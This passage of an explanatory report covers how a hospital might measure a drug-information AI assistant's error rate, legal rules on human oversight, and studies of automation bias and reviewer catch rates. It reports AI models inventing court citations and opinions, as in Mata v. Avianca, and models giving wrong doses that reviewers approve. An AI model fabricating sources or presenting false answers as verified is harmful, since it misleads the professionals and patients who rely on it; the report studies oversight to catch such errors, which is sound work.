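| Qwen3-8B with all the relevant documents | 18.0 | 18.0 |

Qwen gets so few answers right that the judge's errors cancel out and its score stays the same. The judge wrongly rejects 15% of Qwen's few correct answers and wrongly accepts 3% of its many incorrect ones. A strict judge therefore lowers the scores of the best models most, and here it shrinks GPT-4o's lead over Qwen from 50 points to 41.

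The Qwen figure is the least reliable because people checked the judge only on GPT-4o's answers, and Fiedler's biology example shows how large an error this can cause. The table of human marks also gives percentages but not the number of answers marked. If people marked 300 answers, the 85.0% would be uncertain by about 5 points either way.

### A few human marks and many machine marks

The hospital could also skip sensitivity and specificity and correct the average directly. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the grader's average over a large set of replies, then adds the average difference between human and machine marks on a small random sample:

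estimate = machine's rate on the large set + (human rate − machine's rate on the sample)

Suppose a grader checks 10,000 replies from the assistant's logs against the regulator's product information and flags 6.7% as wrong. Pharmacists check another 300 replies, chosen at random, and find 16 wrong (5.3%). The grader flags 20 of those 300 (6.7%), including 14 of the 16 that the pharmacists found. The grader's rate is therefore 1.3 percentage points too high on this sample, and subtracting that from its 6.7% on the larger sample gives an estimated true error rate of about 5.4%.

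A refined version called PPI++ multiplies the machine's contribution by a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (machine's rate on the large set − machine's rate on the sample)

The team sets λ to make the interval as narrow as possible, which here means about 0.67. The three options compare like this:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacists' 300 marks alone | 5.3% | 2.8–7.9% |
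| Prediction-powered inference | 5.4% | 3.5–7.3% |
| PPI++ | 5.4% | 3.7–7.0% |

When the grader is useless, λ falls to nearly zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human marks. This makes PPI++ much safer than the Rogan–Gladen formula, though it can still be wrong. In Fiedler's biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 didn't include the true value.

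How much human work it saves depends on how closely the two sets of marks agree, and this gets worse as the assistant gets better. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and an unlimited supply of machine-marked replies:

| True error rate | Share flagged by the grader | 300 human marks are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 6.7% | 800 |
| 2% | 3.8% | 517 |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 358 |

At an error rate of 0.5%, about four in five of the machine's flags are false alarms, so they are a poor guide to where the real errors are. A hospital that most needs precision, because its assistant is already good and the remaining errors are dangerous, therefore saves the least.

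Lee and colleagues similarly ask when the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a more precise result than spending the same human effort on marking answers alone. By their condition, the hospital's grader is worth using only if the true error rate is above about 3%. They also tested seven current judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and found that marking by people alone was more precise than using any of them. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to be worth using. Both tests measure preferences, so they don't show whether a judge is worth using for factual answers, where one with a sound reference should do better.

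Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because prediction-powered inference gives a wrong estimate if the human-marked sample has a different error rate from the rest, as it would if the pharmacists marked only questions they found interesting. The formula still works with such a sample, but only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates everywhere, and Fiedler found that it may not. A hospital with one assistant can draw its 300 replies at random from the ones it wants to measure, so PPI++ is probably the better choice.

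### Averages that hide dangerous errors

Even a perfectly measured average can point to the wrong assistant. Here are two invented versions, with a harm weight that says how many wrong brand names would be as bad as one error of each kind:

| Kind of question | Share of questions | Harm weight | Version A's error rate | Version B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand names | 70% | 1 | 8% | 4% |
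| Interactions | 25% | 10 | 4% | 4% |
| Maximum doses | 5% | 100 | 1% | 3% |

Version B is wrong on 4.0% of questions overall, compared with 6.7% for version A, so it makes about 40% fewer errors. To compare the harm, the team multiplies share, error rate and weight, and adds up the results. For 1,000 questions, A scores 56 + 100 + 50 = 206 and B scores 28 + 100 + 150 = 278, so B does 35% more harm despite making fewer errors.

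Published averages can hide differences of this kind too. Jackson and colleagues found that the leading models in the six fields of AA-Omniscience came from three companies, and they advise choosing a model based on the intended use rather than its overall score.

With the other weights fixed, B does more harm whenever the weight for maximum doses is above 28. The pharmacists therefore only need to agree on whether that weight is above or below 28, not that it is exactly 100. The team should still publish the three error rates separately, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply their own.

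In a random sample of 1,000, only 50 questions would be about maximum doses, so even with no errors, the 3 ÷ n rule would only put their error rate below 6%. Survey statisticians have a standard rule for dividing up a sample, which makes each group's size proportional to

share × harm weight × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

Using version A's rates as a rough guess, the team would ask about 160 questions on brand names, 415 on interactions and 425 on maximum doses. Finding no errors in the 425 answers would put the rate for maximum doses below 0.7%. If the team assumes that a group's rate is zero, the rule assigns that group no questions, so the rule needs a minimum number of questions for every dangerous group.

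Errors within one group also differ in severity, so a pharmacist should rate the likely harm of each wrong answer as well as each question, preferably without knowing which version gave the answer.

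## Decisions that must stay with a person

Whether nurses can act on the assistant's answers without checking them depends on both how often the answers are wrong and what happens when they are wrong.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

Four things matter about an error: how badly it can hurt someone, whether the harm is reversible, how many people it affects, and whether someone is likely to notice it in time. Article 7 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, includes the first three among its criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list. The article treats harm to health as not easily reversible.

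Four uses of the hospital's assistant compare like this when the answer is wrong:

| Use | Severity | Can staff undo it? | People affected | Will anyone notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a leaflet | Low | Yes, by fetching the right one | One | Usually, since the drug's name is on the front |
| Checking whether two drugs interact | Moderate to severe | Often, if they stop one drug early | One | Sometimes, from symptoms or a blood test |
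| Supplying the adult limit for a ward's dosing chart | Severe | They can correct the chart, but not doses already given | Every patient on the drug | Probably not, because staff check doses against the chart |
| Setting a child's dose | Severe, sometimes fatal | Often not | One | Perhaps not before the child has had it |

A mistake in the chart may do more harm than a mistake in the child's dose, though the dose is the more obvious worry. To use invented figures, suppose a wrong limit on the chart affects 200 patients before anyone corrects it, and each has a 2% chance of serious harm. The expected number of serious injuries is four, compared with 0.5 for a wrong dose that gives one child a 50% chance of serious harm. Even the leaflet carries some risk, because a nurse will notice if it covers the wrong drug but may not notice if it is last year's edition.

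The error rate is not one of the four criteria. Choosing a child's dose is a high-stakes decision even when the assistant is very good and gets only one dose in 1,000 wrong.

Laws often list fields instead of assessing each use. California's definition of a high-risk system, quoted by the State Assembly, covers decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect", including those that affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. A list like this is easier to apply but less precise. For example, it clearly covers refusing someone treatment, but it is less clear whether it covers choosing the dose.

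### Four ways to involve a person

A pharmacist can *decide with the model's help*, working out a child's dose herself and consulting the assistant as she would a reference book. She can *approve each output*, so that the assistant proposes a dose and nothing reaches the ward until she signs it off. Engineers call this keeping a human in the loop. Or she can *monitor* the log while answers go straight to nurses, and correct an answer or switch the assistant off. Someone can also *hear appeals* from patients or parents afterwards.

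Approval takes a lot of staff time. If staff ask 2,000 dose questions a week and each check takes three minutes, checking takes 100 hours a week, more than two full-time jobs. Monitoring takes less time but misses more errors. If 20 of those 2,000 answers are wrong and the pharmacist reads a random 100, she can expect to see one of the wrong answers, probably after a nurse has acted on it.

Appeals work for decisions such as a refused loan, where the applicant knows the outcome and the bank can still lend the money later. They do little for a child who has already been given an overdose, and the parents may never learn that the dose was wrong.

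Monitoring is probably enough for leaflets. A pharmacist could approve the interaction checks, at least for drugs with serious known risks. The chart and the child's dose should stay with someone who works out the figure from the regulator's current information before seeing the assistant's answer. In practice these roles overlap, since a tired doctor who copies the assistant's dose is still formally making the decision. Much of the law on human oversight is about that problem.

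### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a high-risk system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the provider's duties. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot when it is malfunctioning
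- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop it safely.

Human oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a person can sometimes monitor the system instead of approving every output. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

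The hospital would be the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and report the risk. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams assume an organisational chart proves oversight. A more convincing record would show that the pharmacist had time to check doses and had sometimes rejected one.

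The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note from 3 December, gives the same dates.

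One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard, on quality management. But the new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

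Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on its intended use. Under EU law, software intended to inform treatment decisions generally counts as a medical device, so an assistant that recommends children's doses would probably come under the August 2028 date, while one that only finds leaflets probably wouldn't. Having a person sign off may not change the classification. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes draft Commission guidance on employment systems, under which what matters most is how much the system actually influences a decision, even if a person formally makes it.

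The rules also leave a large gap for older systems. A system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A private hospital that buys an assistant in 2027 might therefore use it for years without being bound by these duties. It would still be sensible to follow Articles 14 and 26, since a wrong dose is just as harmful when the duties don't apply.

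### When a human decision is really automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data.

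In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to get around the word "solely" by having someone click "approve". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

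The judgment concerned credit, and the Court didn't define how strongly is too strongly. By analogy, though, if a hospital's nurses gave whatever dose the assistant proposed, a court might treat the assistant's answer as the decision. The GDPR may also change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states have agreed a negotiating position on amending it, but talks with the European Parliament can't start until its members agree on their own position.

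Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The Act is more permissive than the GDPR in that it generally allows significant automated decisions, as long as people can get information about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps much tighter limits on decisions that use health data, which would include most dosing decisions.

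The Act doesn't specify what makes involvement meaningful. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted under the GDPR give a useful minimum. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A pharmacist who sees only "20 mg, approve?" doesn't meet that standard, because she can't see the child's weight or kidney function.

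### California's two laws of 2026

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law on dismissals and another on health care. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the first, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not discipline or dismiss someone by relying solely on an automated system. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the system's output if that person can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must also receive written notice that the system was the main basis for the decision.

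National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags a worker as chronically absent. A reviewer who opens the personnel file finds that the worker was on protected leave, so the employer can't act on the flag.

That example works because the reviewer looked at a second source. The law also lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the data that produced it, so a reviewer could check the same timecards and confirm the mistake. The law doesn't define "primarily", but in a civil action the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation, which a large company may hardly notice, though courts can also award damages.

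The second law is closer to the hospital's case. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), health facilities may not let AI independently perform a clinical function that legally requires a licence, or direct unlicensed staff in performing one. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment. Helping patients find information at their request is exempt if it involves no professional judgment. The assistant could therefore run a leaflet search for a patient who asked, but it couldn't prescribe a child's dose by itself.

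An earlier version of the bill went further. In May, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described it as requiring facilities to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on a system's output. The final version protects a doctor's ability to disagree with the assistant, but it doesn't guarantee the doctor will think about the answer before accepting it.

### What developers demand

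Companies that sell access to language models set their own conditions for their use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in listed sensitive areas, including medicine, law, credit and insurance.

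Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires products that give consumers advice on health, law or finance to have a qualified professional review the content before it goes out, and to tell the consumer that AI was involved. The requirement covers consumer-facing uses, so it probably doesn't apply to an assistant that only hospital staff consult. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits automated decisions "without human supervision" if they materially harm people's rights in fields such as health care, finance and law. Monitoring might satisfy that wording, whereas Anthropic's rule requires approval before the consumer sees the advice.

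These are contract terms, so mainly the developer can enforce them, and it can rarely see whether a pharmacist has read an answer properly. The terms also make the customer do the work of oversight and take much of the responsibility for it.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. First, research suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, since they often miss an algorithm's errors or override it when it is right. Second, because the policies are based on the assumption that people can, they make it acceptable to adopt tools that would otherwise look too flawed to use, and they let the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

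In a 2016 Wisconsin case, the defendant, Eric Loomis, objected to a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending and whose workings the company kept secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they weren't the deciding factor. The court thus permitted the tool partly because judges could use their discretion, although nobody had shown that judges could tell a bad score from a good one.

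The hospital could shift blame in the same way without intending to. If it assigns one pharmacist, working 35 hours a week, to approve all 2,000 doses, she has about a minute for each. When she approves a wrong one, the record will show her signature, but not the manager's decision to hire only one pharmacist. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

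One reply is that flawed review may still be better than none, and that people have reasons besides accuracy to want a human decision-maker, such as being able to explain their circumstances. Green's proposal partly allows for this, because he doesn't ask agencies to remove people. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get democratic approval before adopting the tool.

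Another reply is that newer rules require better oversight than those he surveyed. The AI Act names automation bias and requires that reviewers have authority and support, and SB 947 requires discarding any output that nobody can corroborate. This answers some of his criticism, but being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, and neither SB 947 nor AB 1979 requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. On blame, the California board described another 2026 bill that would stop employers from retaliating against health workers solely for overriding a system or relying on it. But the workers would still have to meet the usual standard of care, so the pharmacist with one minute per dose could still face a complaint to her licensing board even if she kept her job.

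His argument is probably strongest for predictions such as reoffending, where a judge has no correct answer to look up. A pharmacist can check a dose limit against the regulator's current information, so her review is more likely to work if she has time for it. The hospital can still adopt his burden of proof. Before launch, it could mix known wrong doses into the pharmacists' normal workload and count how many they stop. If they miss too many, the hospital should give them more time or not use the assistant for children's doses.

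## How well people catch a model's errors

A pharmacist who approves the assistant's doses protects patients only if she stops the wrong ones. Suppose the assistant gives 40 mg for the invented drug whose limit is now 20 mg. She can catch the error only if she knows the drug well enough to question the figure and has time to look it up. She needs the regulator's current information, because the hospital's outdated guide still allows 40 mg. She also needs the authority to reject the answer, which the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

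All this is useless unless something makes her doubt this particular answer, which reads just like the right ones she approves every day.

More time may not stop people from accepting a model's errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they changed a correct judgment to match the system's wrong one. This share was about the same with and without time pressure, although the experts' estimates were further off under pressure. The 560 assessments include those in which the system was right, so when it was wrong, the experts must have followed it more than 7% of the time.

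### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias means checking a machine's output too little. It leads to two kinds of error, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the pharmacist approves 40 mg. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the machine didn't flag, such as a drug interaction the assistant left out.

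The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the bias to people overlooking signs of an error, believing that the system's judgment is better than their own, or taking a mental shortcut. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

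| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Extensive | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated and made errors far more often than most hospitals would tolerate, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary practice.

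People skilled at reading scans can do worse with software's help. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study of software that marks possible cancers on scans. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best, a loss that an average over all readers would hide.

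Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking a dose is a different task, but the pharmacist is in a similar position. If 1% of the assistant's answers are wrong, she could approve everything unread and be right 99% of the time, and she would get no feedback about the other 1%. A more accurate assistant would give her even less practice at finding errors.

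### Trials with planted errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of what happens when a language model gives doctors bad advice. The team published the results as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. Half of the doctors saw error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Three physicians then scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in:

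| Measure | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3–19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0–26.6) |

These figures are averages over all six cases. If the advice did no harm in the three cases where it was sound, the reasoning score must have fallen by about 28 points in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

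The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the 14 points may be the benefit that the first group got from correct advice, rather than harm to the second. An older simulated study of 223 health professionals did have such a baseline, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no AI advice.

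The error rate in the trial, half of all cases, was also far higher than it would be in a hospital. This could have made the doctors more suspicious than they would be on a ward, in which case the trial understates the problem. But the trial could also overstate it, because written cases leave out the patient, the nurse and the blood test that might expose a mistake later.

### When the errors are the model's own

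In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They studied the mistakes CORA made itself instead of planting errors. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

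Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts that Chanda and colleagues publish also make it possible to work out how the physicians did when CORA was right and when it was wrong:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA was wrong in 92 cases, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in only about a third of them. In 48 of the cases, they had been right before they saw CORA's answer, and they kept their answer in 31. In the other 44, they had been wrong beforehand, and they never switched to the right answer.

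### Is a person with AI better than either alone?

CORA alone was right on 644 of the 736 occasions, or 87.5%. The physicians therefore did much better with CORA than without it, but worse than if they had simply copied its answers. The reason is a matter of arithmetic:

team's right answers = model's right answers + wrong ones the person fixes − right ones the person spoils

The number of answers a team gets right is the number the model gets right alone, plus the wrong answers the person fixes, minus the right answers the person spoils. Here that is 644 + 31 − 67 = 608. A team beats the model only if the person fixes more answers than they spoil. This gets harder as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

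*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The teams also lost accuracy on tasks that involved making a decision, but did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few used a modern chatbot.

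Later trials with language models mostly had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Since GPT-4 did better alone but access to it hardly helped, the doctors who had it must often have failed to use its correct answers.

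*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Neither trial showed that a doctor working with a model is necessarily better than the model alone. Most of this evidence comes from static written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. Such cases suit a model because someone has already gathered the facts.

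The hospital still has reason to keep the pharmacist once the assistant outperforms her. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could not look up anything beyond what CORA showed them, so when they rejected a right answer, they usually gave a wrong one. A pharmacist who rejects a right dose looks it up, which causes a few minutes' delay. She can also see the patient's record. However, the trials undermine the assumption that adding a person always improves accuracy.

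### Invented citations in court

Courts provide evidence from outside the laboratory. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, and can use CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, to check in seconds whether a cited case exists.

Lawyers still file briefs that cite cases invented by AI models. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers submitted a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

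Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation isn't enough for inclusion, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He finds cases through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives his count as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

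Most of these cases involve people who represented themselves and had no professional training in checking citations, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Those lawyers had the knowledge, evidence and authority to catch the errors, but their duty to check did not ensure that they did so. Some may have lacked time. In October 2025, an analysis at Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms, although such firms are also very common.

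The database can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings are written with AI. Charlotin also can't count fabrications that no judge noticed or that a lawyer caught before filing. A rise in the total may therefore reflect more use of AI, more alert judges or a better search for cases.

A fall in cases is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with only about 200. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. He may be right, but the latest figures could grow as he finds more decisions.

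Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors to catch. Hicks lists harder ones. A real case may not support the point it is cited for, and someone has to read it to find out. A decision that a higher court has overturned can look sound to a reader without a citator, a service that tracks later rulings. A well-written brief may concede a point that the lawyer should have fought, and only a lawyer who knows the client will notice. The pharmacist's errors range similarly, from a drug that doesn't exist to a normal dose that is wrong for one patient.

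### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance. If the pharmacist writes down 20 mg before she sees the assistant's 40 mg, the disagreement gives her a reason to doubt. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA disagreed and was wrong. Answering first also saves no work, since the pharmacist has to find every dose herself, so the hospital should probably reserve it for the most dangerous doses.

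*Sources beside each claim.* These help when the answer is right and can do harm when it is wrong. The figures from Chanda and colleagues show how often physicians did the right thing when they and CORA disagreed and one of them was correct:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician switched to its answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
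| CORA wrong, physician kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so other differences between the questions could explain part of the result. A subtle question, for instance, might both produce a convincing source and make the physician hesitate. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions. But the difference is very large, and it fits the danger described earlier, that a real source can support a false claim, as the hospital's old guide does. Showing the date of each source might help, though the study didn't test that.

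*Explanations.* It seems natural that a reviewer who sees the model's reasoning will spot the flaw in it. The evidence is mostly against this:

- In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* cites, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.
- In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors often failed to improve, or got worse, after seeing a biased answer. Showing them the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce the effect, although the study's estimates of its size are extremely imprecise.
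- *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations occasionally increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This may explain the mixed results. An explanation such as "10 mg per kg × 4 kg = 40 mg" lets the pharmacist check both the patient's weight and the multiplication. A paragraph on why the drug is generally well tolerated doesn't help her check the dose, and may only make 40 mg sound more plausible.

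A randomised trial from 2026 supports highlighting a model's uncertainty. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors with AI training on six cases, with errors planted in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

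The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. It may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because the researchers planted the errors and there was no particular reason for the three models to share them. Models tend to make real errors on the same questions, as Davidson and colleagues found for old share prices. If all three models learned the 40 mg limit in training, the light will be green even though the dose is wrong, which could be worse than having no light.

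Two pharmacists who each catch 70% of an AI assistant's errors would together catch 91% if their misses were unrelated (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If they both rely on the same outdated guide, they will miss the same errors, and the second pharmacist will add almost nothing. The second pharmacist should also not see the first one's verdict, because a colleague's approval might mislead them as much as the assistant's answer does. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

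The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably. Because all of them were trained, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It does show that a hospital can't treat a training certificate as proof that a reviewer will catch errors.

A sensible combination would be for pharmacists to work out children's doses themselves first, and for the assistant to show, for every other dose, the exact passage it came from and the date. Hardly any of these studies tested remedies in combination or on drug doses, so the hospital has to measure whether its own version works.

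### Measuring the catch rate

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer detects. The hospital can't calculate it from its records, because they don't show which approved answers were wrong. It can measure the rate by planting known errors, as Huang and colleagues did with their specialists. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

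Suppose the team plants 50 wrong doses and the pharmacist finds 35, a catch rate of 70%. With k = 35 and n = 50, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of 56% to 81%, so she might miss between 19% and 44% of such errors. Narrowing the interval to about 5 percentage points either side would take about 320 planted errors. Results for smaller groups are less precise. If ten of the 50 errors concern children and she finds seven, the interval runs from 40% to 89%.

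How the team plants the errors affects the result:

- *They should resemble real ones.* The best source is the assistant's own past mistakes, such as old limits or adult doses for children. A dose of 4,000 mg is too easy to spot.
- *They should stay rare.* If staff ask 2,000 dose questions a week and 1% of the answers are wrong, 50 planted errors in one week would raise the share of wrong answers to 3.4%, and the pharmacist might become unusually alert. Five a week for ten weeks would raise it only to about 1.2%.
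- *She shouldn't know which they are.* The team should tell the pharmacists that it plants errors, but not when.
- *They must never reach a patient.* The software has to withdraw a planted answer as soon as she approves it, and show her the right one.
- *Several pharmacists should take part.* Fifty errors given to one person show how well that person checks. If one of five pharmacists catches almost nothing, the team needs to see this in separate results.

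Planted errors can still be easier or harder to catch than the assistant's real ones. To check for this, a second pharmacist can look up a random sample of approved answers from scratch, but this takes far more work. At a catch rate of 70%, 6 of the week's 20 wrong answers get through, or about one in 330 approved answers, so the second pharmacist would have to check about 3,300 to find ten errors.

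Many organisations report the *override rate* instead, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. It is easy to collect and says little on its own. Here are two invented pharmacists who each review 2,000 answers, 20 of them wrong:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist A | 18 | 2 | 1% | 90% |
| Pharmacist B | 4 | 16 | 1% | 20% |

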